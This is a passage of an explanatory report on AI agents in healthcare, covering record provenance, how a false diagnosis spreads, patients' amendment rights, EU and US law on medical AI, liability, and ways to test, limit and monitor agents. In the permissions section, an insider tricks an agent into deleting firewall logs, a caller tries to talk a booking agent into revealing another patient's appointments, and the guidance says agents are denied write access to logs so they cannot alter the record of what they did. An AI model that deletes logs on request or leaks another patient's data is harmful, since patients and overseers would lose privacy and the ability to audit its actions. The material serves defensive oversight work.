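In FHIR, "agent" means anyone or anything that took part, so the word covers both Dr Lee and the software.

With such entries, a hospital that discovered a fault in version 4.2 could find everything that version had written. It could also compare the epilepsy entry with the recording. The entries still would not show how the model reasoned or how carefully Dr Lee read the draft.

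The standard makes this possible but does not require it. A Provenance record must name at least one participant, but the source data are optional, so a system could name only Dr Lee and still comply.

There is little public evidence on what deployed systems record. The core data that certified American EHRs must be able to exchange include the time of an entry and the author's organisation, but not the version of an AI model. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends logging which agent acted, for which patient, on what data, when and with what result. Its list does not include the model version or the person who approved the action. Without these details, a hospital would have to use the dates of software updates to guess which notes a faulty version wrote.

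Patients can see less than clinicians can. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, entitles them to a copy of the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, but this usually excludes audit logs. Patients can also request a list of disclosures, but it omits those made for treatment, payment and the provider's own operations, which are most of them. In 2011, the US health department proposed giving patients the right to a report of everyone who had opened their electronic record, but it never put the rule into force. Some hospitals may release an audit log on request, and patients who sue can demand it.

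Patients can usually read their notes, because federal rules have required most providers to release them promptly in electronic form since 2021. Utah's waiver exempts Doctronic's prescription system from the state's own rules on keeping and sharing records. Even when patients can read a note, they may not be able to tell that AI wrote it, because a signed note may carry only the doctor's name.

### How one false diagnosis spreads

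A small mistake in a patient's record is hard to undo. In one invented example, a patient told Dr Lee that her brother has epilepsy, but the software wrote that the patient has it. Dr Lee signed the note at the end of a busy morning.

Before signing, he could have fixed the mistake by deleting one line. The following months make it much harder:

| Time | What happens to the diagnosis | Who holds a copy |
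|---|---|---|
| First day | It appears in the signed note and the list of diagnoses | The clinic |
| First week | The clinic refers her to a hospital about her knee and attaches the list | The hospital |
| Second week | The clinic sends her notes to the insurer to get approval for a scan | The insurer |
| Second month | The hospital's AI reads the referral and repeats the diagnosis in a new note | The hospital, twice |
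| Fifth month | An agent preparing orders at the clinic reads the list and advises against bupropion | The clinic, again |

Bupropion is an antidepressant that can cause seizures, so doctors avoid it in people with epilepsy. The agent's advice against it would be correct if the patient had epilepsy. She gets a different drug, which may suit her less well, and neither she nor her doctor has any reason to connect that choice with a remark about her brother.

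By then, three organisations have epilepsy on file. A doctor who compares their records may take the entries as independent confirmation, although they all come from one sentence. The same thing can happen in a chain of agents, because each agent treats what it receives from the previous one as authoritative, as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns.

When Dr Lee learns of the mistake, he can remove epilepsy from the list in seconds. But clinics normally keep the original text of a signed note and add a correction, because the record has to show what doctors knew when they made their decisions. Another doctor will probably understand the correction, but software that searches old notes for diagnoses may find the original sentence, miss the correction, and put epilepsy back on the list.

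Correcting the clinic's record also leaves the copies unchanged. The hospital's second note does not come directly from the clinic, so someone has to trace it. If every copy carried a Provenance record pointing to its source, software could in principle find them all. But a faxed letter or a scanned page would not carry that record, so software could not trace the copies made from it.

### What patients notice

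The patient is well placed to catch this error because she knows she does not have epilepsy. The best evidence on how often patients find mistakes comes from *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, a survey by Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) at three American health systems. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one of their notes in the previous year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious, or about one in 11 of all the readers.

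Among the mistakes that patients considered very serious, wrong diagnoses were the most common, followed by errors in the medical history. Some patients had found a note in their record about somebody else.

The researchers did not check the patients' reports against what had happened, so some of the reported mistakes may have been disagreements or misunderstandings. Only about 22% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates AI-written notes, so it covers only errors that patients saw in notes written by people and does not show whether AI makes more or fewer.

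Patients who read their notes can catch only the errors they are able to recognise. A patient can spot a disease she never had, a drug she never took or surgery recorded on the wrong knee, but she is unlikely to notice a miscalculated risk score. If the note mentions a scan that nobody ordered, it will look right to her until she realises that no appointment has come. Patients who never open their notes can't catch errors this way, and they may include people who are very ill or read little English.

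### The right to request an amendment

HIPAA gives patients the right to ask a provider or insurer to amend their records. The organisation may require a written request with a reason. It then has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. In the epilepsy example, the diagnosis reached the hospital within a week, so it could spread to many other records before the clinic had to respond.

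The organisation can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. It can also refuse if somebody else created the information, unless the patient gives it reason to think the original source is no longer available. The hospital could therefore send her back to Dr Lee's clinic to have the epilepsy diagnosis that came with the referral corrected.

If the organisation refuses to amend her record, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the organisation must include it, or an accurate summary, whenever it later discloses the disputed information. She can also complain to the health department. A careful reader will see from the statement that the information is disputed, but software that extracts diagnoses from the record may miss it.

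If the clinic accepts her request, it must mark the affected entries and attach or link the correction, but it does not have to delete anything. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people she names and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to her disadvantage. Providers and insurers covered by HIPAA must then amend their own copies.

This duty to pass on the correction is the strongest part of the rule, but it depends on someone knowing where the diagnosis went. The patient may remember the hospital but forget the insurer, or may never have known that the clinic sent her notes there. The clinic could find out from its records of outgoing documents, but it would have a harder time finding the note that the hospital's AI wrote two months later.

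## What the law requires

The right to have a record amended is unusual because the patient can use it herself. Most rules on medical AI bind the companies that build the software or the hospitals that run it, and help her only indirectly. A patient who thinks an agent has wronged her might want to be told that it was an AI, get an explanation, have a person decide instead, have the action reversed, or be compensated.

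### Being told that it was an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has given people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Someone who calls a clinic in Lisbon must therefore be told if the voice is software, unless that is obvious. The article covers conversations, so it does not give the caller a right to know about a program that ranks the waiting list in the background.

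The United States mostly leaves it to the states to decide when patients must be told that AI is being used. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, stay on the screen during an online chat, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call.

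Much of what agents do falls under two exceptions. The law does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills, so an agent that only books visits does not have to disclose that it is an AI. The law also requires no notice if a licensed human provider has read and reviewed the message.

The second exception is defensible because a doctor who reviews a reply takes responsibility for it, and patients would soon ignore a notice that came with every message. But the law does not specify how closely the doctor has to read. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies, and a clinic in California could have sent all of those replies without a notice. Without a notice, the patient has no reason to read more carefully, even though she may be the only person left who could catch the mistake.

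Since January 2026, Texas has gone further by requiring providers to tell patients about AI used in their care by the day treatment begins, except in an emergency.

State laws like these face some federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department and other agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national policy and raised the prospect of lawsuits and lost funding, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. The order does not itself repeal any state law.

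### Getting reasons

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a hospital or public body bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

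A patient has a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act only if the AI system is for one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. An AI system is also high-risk if it is covered by a product law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and the product needs certification by an outside body. Article 86 does not apply to a system that is high-risk only for this reason.

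| Use in healthcare | High-risk? | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare services | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosis or treatment software that needs outside certification | Yes, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
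| Booking, billing and dictation | Usually not | No date |

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, leaves out some that matter to patients. It covers pricing by private health insurers but does not mention an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan. A system that sorts non-urgent patients for a family doctor may be high-risk as a medical device without being listed in Annex III. In that case, the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

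In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both deadlines to the dates in the table. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation does not specify which date applies to a system on both lists, such as emergency triage software that is also a certified device.

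The Omnibus postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Until the classification article applies, patients probably have nothing to invoke Article 86 against.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital could install a triage agent in November 2027 and keep using it outside the rules for as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Companies that sell agents often replace the underlying language model, and it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant change.

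Smart Triage follows fixed rules, so it would be a borderline case of an AI system under EU law. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, but the Omnibus includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that certification bodies may assess. The same list includes agentic AI in a catch-all category for emerging technologies.

Explaining what an AI agent did depends on having a record of it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 26, the hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That is long enough to trace a wrong booking, but a missing penicillin allergy may come to light only after three years, when the logs may have been deleted. Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log mostly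 open, setting minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

The logs are for the hospital, the developer and the authorities, and neither article gives the patient access to them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can request her personal data, which may include part of a log. If software alone made a significant decision about her, the GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

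The European Commission may still reduce the AI Act's requirements for medical devices. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does. It may then limit the Act's duties for the products that law covers, including the duties on logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14), as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

American patients have no general right to an explanation of an AI decision about their care. Insurers have to give a reason when they refuse coverage, but a clinic does not have to explain why its agent offered a patient a later appointment.

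### Having a person decide

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

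These duties concern the hospital's staff. A patient who wants to demand a human decision must instead rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed with her explicit consent and in a few other cases, but she can then usually give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

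The word "solely" weakens the rule, because if a nurse clicks to accept every rating, the hospital can argue that the nurse decided. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a triage rating that nurses almost never change.

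In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition. One is software that supports a healthcare facility's administrative work, such as scheduling appointments, billing and determining eligibility for health benefits. The FDA therefore does not regulate most booking, billing and prior authorization agents.

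Congress treated scheduling software as an administrative tool with little direct bearing on a patient's health. That made sense for a calendar program in 2016, but it fits less well when an agent hears a caller mention tightness in her chest and postpones her check-up by three weeks. If the agent also tells callers how urgently they need care, that function may count as a medical device even though the booking function doesn't.

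Congress also excluded some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
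4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion matters most for AI. The current text, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, recommends that the developer explain in plain language what data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in studies. The software should also flag missing patient information, such as a test result.

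How the FDA treats software also depends on whether a doctor has time to review its output. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary data, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. The guidance does not define the point between these two cases at which a decision becomes time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists this among the open questions.

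This test is poorly suited to an agent that acts by itself, because it assumes that software makes a recommendation and a professional considers it before acting. When an agent renews a prescription on its own, no professional can review the basis for the recommendation before the renewal. A later review is not a substitute, because the patient may already have the tablets.

Agents that deal directly with patients do not meet the third criterion. The FDA regards software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, however good its explanations are. But the agency also has policies of not enforcing its requirements for many low-risk devices, and Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address tools for patients any further. A company can therefore conclude that its agent is probably a device and still not know whether the FDA will enforce those requirements.

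The test has another weakness, even for software that only drafts: it requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that she do so. The FDA does, however, discuss automation bias at some length and take the degree of automation into account.

The FDA recognizes that agents need a different approach. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One idea is to judge risk on two scales: how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. The second scale runs from giving a risk score to prescribing medication, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also questions whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive.

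This approach is based on how independently an agent acts, which is a better question than whether a physician could in theory examine its reasoning. A renewal agent would rank near the top for independence whether or not a physician could do so. But National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October.

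### Whether software may prescribe at all

The Utah pilot raises the more basic question of whether federal law lets an AI system authorise a prescription. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh discussed this in a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, and Gerke set out the argument in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

Gerke sees two legal problems with the Utah pilot. First, if the system is a medical device, it would typically need FDA authorisation before anyone uses it, even in a pilot. Second, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the prescriber, a "practitioner licensed by law", to authorise a refill, and Gerke reads that phrase as meaning a licensed human. Utah can waive its own rules but not a federal statute, so she concludes that the pilot might be breaking the law.

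According to the Utah broadcaster KSL, Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

The division between state and federal authority in American law gives the company's position some support. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products and has traditionally stayed out of how doctors use them. Software that does a doctor's job involves both a product and the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over such devices.

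But the argument needs a practitioner, and Utah has not made the AI one. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that the state only agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws. Agreeing not to punish unlicensed practice does not grant a licence. The better defence is that each renewal carries a human physician's name. While a physician approves every renewal in advance, that physician has plainly authorised it. Once the system sends renewals by itself, Doctronic would have to argue that a physician can authorise a prescription without having seen it.

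A state that formally licensed AI would have a stronger case. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license it, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Its policy director, Adam Meier, attributes much of the opposition to doctors' economic fears. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

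The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a practitioner under federal drug law if a state statute authorises the technology to prescribe the drug and the FDA has authorised it as a device. The bill would not legalise Doctronic's current system, because Doctronic relies on an agreement with a state office rather than a state statute, and the FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbot. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

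The FDA has so far taken no enforcement action, which protects the company only while the agency's leaders keep to the policy. Pharmacists still face legal risk, at least in theory, because dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription is a federal offence, and a pharmacist who fills an AI renewal relies on someone else's view that it is valid.

### Having an action reversed

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a general rule on undoing what an AI system has done, because it includes the ability to reverse the system's output. This covers the system's decision but not its consequences. A hospital meets the requirement if a nurse can change a triage rating from routine to urgent. The article does not require anyone to find the patient, bring her in sooner or tell other hospitals that received the wrong rating. It also sets no deadline, so a reversal five weeks after the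 error counts the same as one made that day.

Regulators have stronger powers over the product. European regulators can have an unsafe AI system withdrawn from the market, and the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous device. These measures stop further errors but don't correct past ones. Taking a faulty renewal agent offline, for example, would not cancel the prescriptions it had already sent.

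American patients who want to correct an AI agent's individual actions depend on rules written for other purposes. They can appeal an insurer's refusal and ask for an amendment to their record. There is no such procedure for a wrong booking or urgency rating, and patients can only cancel a mistaken renewal as they would any other prescription. Clinics usually correct these mistakes when somebody points them out, but the patient has to notice the mistake and rely on the clinic's goodwill.

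### Getting compensation

If an AI agent's mistake injures a patient and no clinician made the decision, it is not obvious whom the patient should sue. The hypothetical patient described earlier would face this problem if she had a serious bleed after an AI system renewed her meloxicam, even though she had told it about her blood thinner. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin write that the rules on liability for AI in care decisions "are not yet fully settled".

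| Possible defendant | Her claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The physician named on the prescription | Malpractice | The physician never saw the case |
| The clinic or company that runs the agent | Negligence in using or supervising it | Courts have no settled standard of care for an agent |
| The developer | A defective product, or negligence | American courts disagree on whether software is a product |
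| The supplier of the language model | The same | The fault may lie in the developer's instructions |
| The pharmacy | Failure to catch the interaction | It may not have known about the blood thinner |

One company may fill several of these roles, as Doctronic does, which makes her task easier. With separate companies, each can blame the others.

In an American negligence case, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. A doctor must provide roughly the care that a competent colleague would have provided. Courts could hold an agent to the same standard, which would be simple and favour the patient. They could instead ask whether the company behind the agent tested and supervised it reasonably. The company might then win even if a competent doctor would never have made the agent's mistake.

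Causation can defeat her even if the mistake is clear. Suppose that 3 in 100 patients like her bleed within a year on the blood thinner alone, and 5 in 100 if they also take meloxicam. The numbers are invented. The share of bleeds due to meloxicam is

(5 − 3) / 5 = 40%.

She has to show that the renewal more likely than not caused her bleed, and 40% is below half. She would need further evidence, such as an ulcer of the kind these painkillers typically cause.

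Logs matter most for showing what went wrong. If a patient says she told the agent about her blood thinner and the company says she did not, a transcript would settle the dispute. Without one, a court would have to rely on her memory of a text conversation that may have taken place a year earlier. Rerunning the software would not resolve the dispute either, because its responses vary and the company has probably updated it.

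American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence, but generally only if it had reason to expect a lawsuit. A federal judge must find that a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side before telling jurors to presume the records were unfavourable. These penalties don't apply if the software never recorded the conversation, so a company that keeps poor records may be safer in court than one that keeps good ones, unless a law requires the records.

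European law has begun to reverse this incentive. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after that date. If a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act lets hospitals delete their logs after six months.

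In the United States, groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinic cannot inspect, but weaker when the clinic chose to let the agent book without approval or left nobody on duty to take its calls.

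The FDA can impose duties on developers, but state law mostly decides who pays an injured patient. Federal approval could make suing harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that passing the FDA's most demanding review protects a device's maker from most claims under state law. Makers of devices that went through the lighter, much more common review usually don't have that protection, and makers of agents the FDA has never reviewed have none. For now, patients harmed by an unreviewed agent may therefore find it easier to sue than patients harmed by a fully approved device.

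## How such agents are tested, limited and monitored

The law leaves hospitals and companies to work out most of the details of supervising an agent. Several groups have published advice on assurance, the evidence and procedures meant to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. Most of this advice is sensible, but very little of it is based on trials.

### Three sets of guidance

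*Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), written by a taskforce on voice AI, offers the guidance that best fits telephone agents. Experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics worked through five examples of clinical use and agreed on the main risks and remedies. They want developers to check the transcription of speech, base the agent's answers on trusted medical knowledge and give it a checklist to cover in every conversation. They also want testers to try to break the rules for escalation, and clinicians to keep the power to override the agent.

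The taskforce also stresses the balance between precision and recall in recognising symptoms. Recall is the share of dangerous symptoms that the agent flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose 20 of 10,000 callers have a dangerous symptom. An agent that flags 180 calls and catches 18 of the 20 has a recall of 90% and a precision of 10%. If the clinic makes it less sensitive, so that it flags 60 calls and catches 12, nurses have a third as many calls to check, but the agent misses six more patients.

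The taskforce's framework rests on agreement among experts, not on a trial, and it is still an unreviewed preprint.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. CHAI (2025) announced the guidance on 17 September 2025. It covers administrative and clinical tools, and asks hospitals to put somebody in charge of AI, find out how vendors tested their products, keep monitoring those products after installation and tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

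The guidance recommends frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks for tools that help with administration. This divides limited staff time reasonably, but a booking agent could easily be misclassified as administrative, even though its work becomes clinical when a caller mentions a symptom.

In June 2026, the week after CHAI released playbooks on AI governance, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains in *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) that the certification assesses how a hospital governs its AI and does not evaluate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore be using an agent that no outsider has tested.

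The most detailed guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six national cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists dozens of controls for designing, installing and running AI agents in general, and is not specific to healthcare. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

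The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Medical records are sensitive, so this advice, taken literally, rules out most of the agents that hospitals now buy. But the guidance also describes safeguards for high-impact actions, which suggests that the agencies expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. The agencies write that current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions, and that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

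### Running the agent without letting it act

A hospital can test an agent in silent mode, also called shadow mode, by running it on real cases while blocking its actions. For example, triage software could rate every request to a practice for a month while staff decide as usual. Clinicians then compare the two sets of decisions and examine the disagreements. The agent's mistakes cannot hurt anyone during the test, and the practice learns how well the agent works with local patients and records.

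In a silent trial, doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer, so their agreement with it is better evidence that the AI is right than agreement in the first phase in Utah. There, physicians review what the AI has already recommended and may lean towards it.

Silent trials suit agents that read documents better than agents that talk. A silent telephone agent can listen to a receptionist's call, but it cannot ask its own questions, which the patient might have answered differently. Tasks with several steps are also a problem. If the software blocks a booking, the calendar does not change, so the agent's next step starts from a situation that would not exist in real use. Silent trials cannot show whether staff will check the agent's work once they depend on it.

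### Widening its freedom in stages

After testing, an organisation can give an agent a few limited tasks and add more as evidence builds up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, which they call "graduated autonomy", along with continuous evaluation and a return to tighter limits after failures. Utah's three phases follow the same idea.

Staging limits how many patients an undiscovered fault can reach. The organisation can withdraw the agent's freedom at any time, but doing so does not undo the actions the agent has already taken. Staging also depends on the agent staying the same. If the company replaces the language model after 250 successful cases, the count should arguably start again, because the earlier model handled those cases.

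The size of each stage determines how much the evidence can show. Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If each renewal has the same chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for the highest error rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time, which they call the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

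If a test finds no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. With 1,000 cases, it is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 250 clean cases cannot rule out a rate that would produce almost 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

The bound is weaker for a particular drug or kind of patient. Utah's list has about 190 drugs. The next table assumes that they fall into nine equal groups, that physicians review 250 renewals in each group and that all the reviews are clean.

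| What the clean record covers | Cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All nine groups together | 2,250 | 0.13% |
| One group, such as blood thinners | 250 | 1.2% |
| Patients with weak kidneys in that group, if they make up 10% | 25 | 11% |
| One drug, if all drugs in the group are equally common | 12 | 22% |

(For the two smallest samples, 3/n is too rough, so the table uses the exact formula.)

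The overall serious error rate of 0.13% is an average across all renewals. A company could truthfully report it even if the system made serious errors in 1.2% of blood thinner renewals and none in the rest.

Testing nine groups separately also gives the system nine chances to be lucky. If the true rate were 1.2% in every group, each group would have a 5% chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one group had one would be

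1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). In the experiment with planted errors in AI-drafted replies, physicians caught about a third. At that rate, 250 cases in which reviewers found no serious errors would give a bound of 3.6% instead of 1.2%.

### What a monthly sample can find

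Once an agent works without prior approval, reviewers often read only a sample of its work. As with the triage reviews, a random 5% sample usually misses rare errors. If the agent makes *k* serious errors in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, however many renewals there were.

| Serious errors in the month | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Chance that a 10% sample includes one |
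|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 59 | 95% | 99.8% |

Suppose an agent has passed a review of 1,000 cases without a serious error and now renews 1,000 prescriptions a month. Its true error rate could still be close to 0.3%, or three serious errors a month. At that rate, reviewers who read 50 renewals a month would take about seven months on average to find the first error, and by then about 21 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

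A random sample still helps detect a sudden large change, such as when an update causes dozens of errors. To find rarer errors, reviewers should read more of the risky cases. Suppose a fifth of the renewals, such as those for blood thinners, contain four-fifths of the serious errors. If reviewers used all 50 readings on these 200 renewals, they would expect to find 0.6 serious errors a month instead of 0.15. They would learn nothing about the other 800, so they would still need some random readings.

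### Deciding which actions need approval

Requiring approval for everything is expensive, so most guidance sorts actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government bodies, asks for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* applies the idea to hospitals:

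| Action | Human approval |
|---|---|
| Reading the record | Not required |
| Sending a message to a clinical inbox | Optional |
| Drafting a message to a patient | A clinician confirms it |
| Submitting a prior authorization request | Optional if the risk is low |
| Changing the list of diagnoses or drugs | Required for each change |
| Placing an order | Required for each order |

Such a table directs the reviewers' attention to orders and drug lists, where an error can quickly hurt someone. But actions of the same type can differ enormously in risk. A question about parking sent to the wrong inbox hardly matters, but a patient could die if a message about chest pain sits in the billing inbox over a weekend, even though a clerk can move either message with one click.

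The handbook calls the delay between an action and its discovery "the relevant safety variable". Hospitals would therefore do better to sort actions by how long they can still be corrected than by whether the software has an undo button.

Limiting what an agent may do alone is difficult because the limit often depends on what the patient said. A clinic might let its agent move appointments on its own unless the caller mentions a symptom. The agent then has to recognise the symptom, so in practice it decides when a human gets involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against this and want designers or operators to make that decision. A separate program that searches transcripts for symptoms would help, though it would miss some too.

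### Narrow permissions

A hospital can limit what an agent could misuse by giving it only the access its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. A booking agent needs the calendar and the patient's contact details, but it does not need to read psychiatric notes or change the medication list. SMART on FHIR, an authorisation standard for health software, lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain types of data, certain patients and a limited session. The record system then rejects any other request.

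Limiting an agent's permissions also protects against people who try to manipulate it. In an example from the cybersecurity guidance, an agent that installs security updates has broad access to a company's files. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent deletes the logs. In a clinic, a caller might try to persuade a booking agent to read out somebody else's appointments. If the software can open only the verified caller's record, the agent can't reveal those appointments, however persuasive the caller is.

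Giving each agent its own identity also keeps its actions from appearing under an employee's name in the audit log. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to the logs so they cannot alter the record of what they did.

Permissions restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but an agent that may book appointments can still book the wrong one. Restrictions can also cause errors. A prescription-renewal agent that cannot read laboratory results is safer for privacy but cannot detect that a patient's kidneys are failing. In practice, too much access may be a more common problem than too little. Many vendors ask for broad access because it simplifies installation, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to negotiate this before they buy.

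### A delay with a chance to cancel

A system can hold an agent's actions for minutes or hours so that a reviewer or the patient has a chance to cancel them, much as some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send". Cancelling is easy during the hold because nothing has left the system yet.

In the earlier meloxicam example, the AI system sent a mistaken renewal at 9:30 and the patient collected the tablets at 17:00. Suppose the system had held the renewal until 15:30 and a physician had reviewed and rejected it at 15:00. The pharmacy would not have received it, and nobody would have needed to send a cancellation or telephone the patient. The patient might also have stopped it herself if a message during the hold had asked whether she took a blood thinner.

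A hold achieves little if nobody reviews the action before the hold ends. If physicians review renewals only on weekdays, a 24-hour hold that begins on Friday evening will end before anyone has opened the case. During a hold, a patient who has run out of tablets may miss a dose, and a held appointment slot is unavailable to others. Holds also cannot be applied to what an agent says during a telephone call.

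A delay before an agent acts works best for actions that are rarely urgent but hard to reverse, such as cancelling an appointment or sending a corrected diagnosis to other organisations. For an urgent referral, a delay could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

### Stopping the agent

If an agent starts making the same mistake repeatedly, staff need a way to stop it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* asks hospitals to settle four things before they install an agent:

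1. the conditions under which it pauses automatically
2. who may pause and restart it
3. how staff will do the work in the meantime
4. how often they will test the mechanism

For an agent that submits prior authorization requests, the automatic trigger might be a sudden change in how often one insurer approves them. For an inbox agent, it might be a jump in messages going to an unusual destination. These triggers can detect a fault that affects many cases, but not a single missed allergy. They would also miss a fault present since the first day, because the hospital would have taken the faulty pattern as normal.

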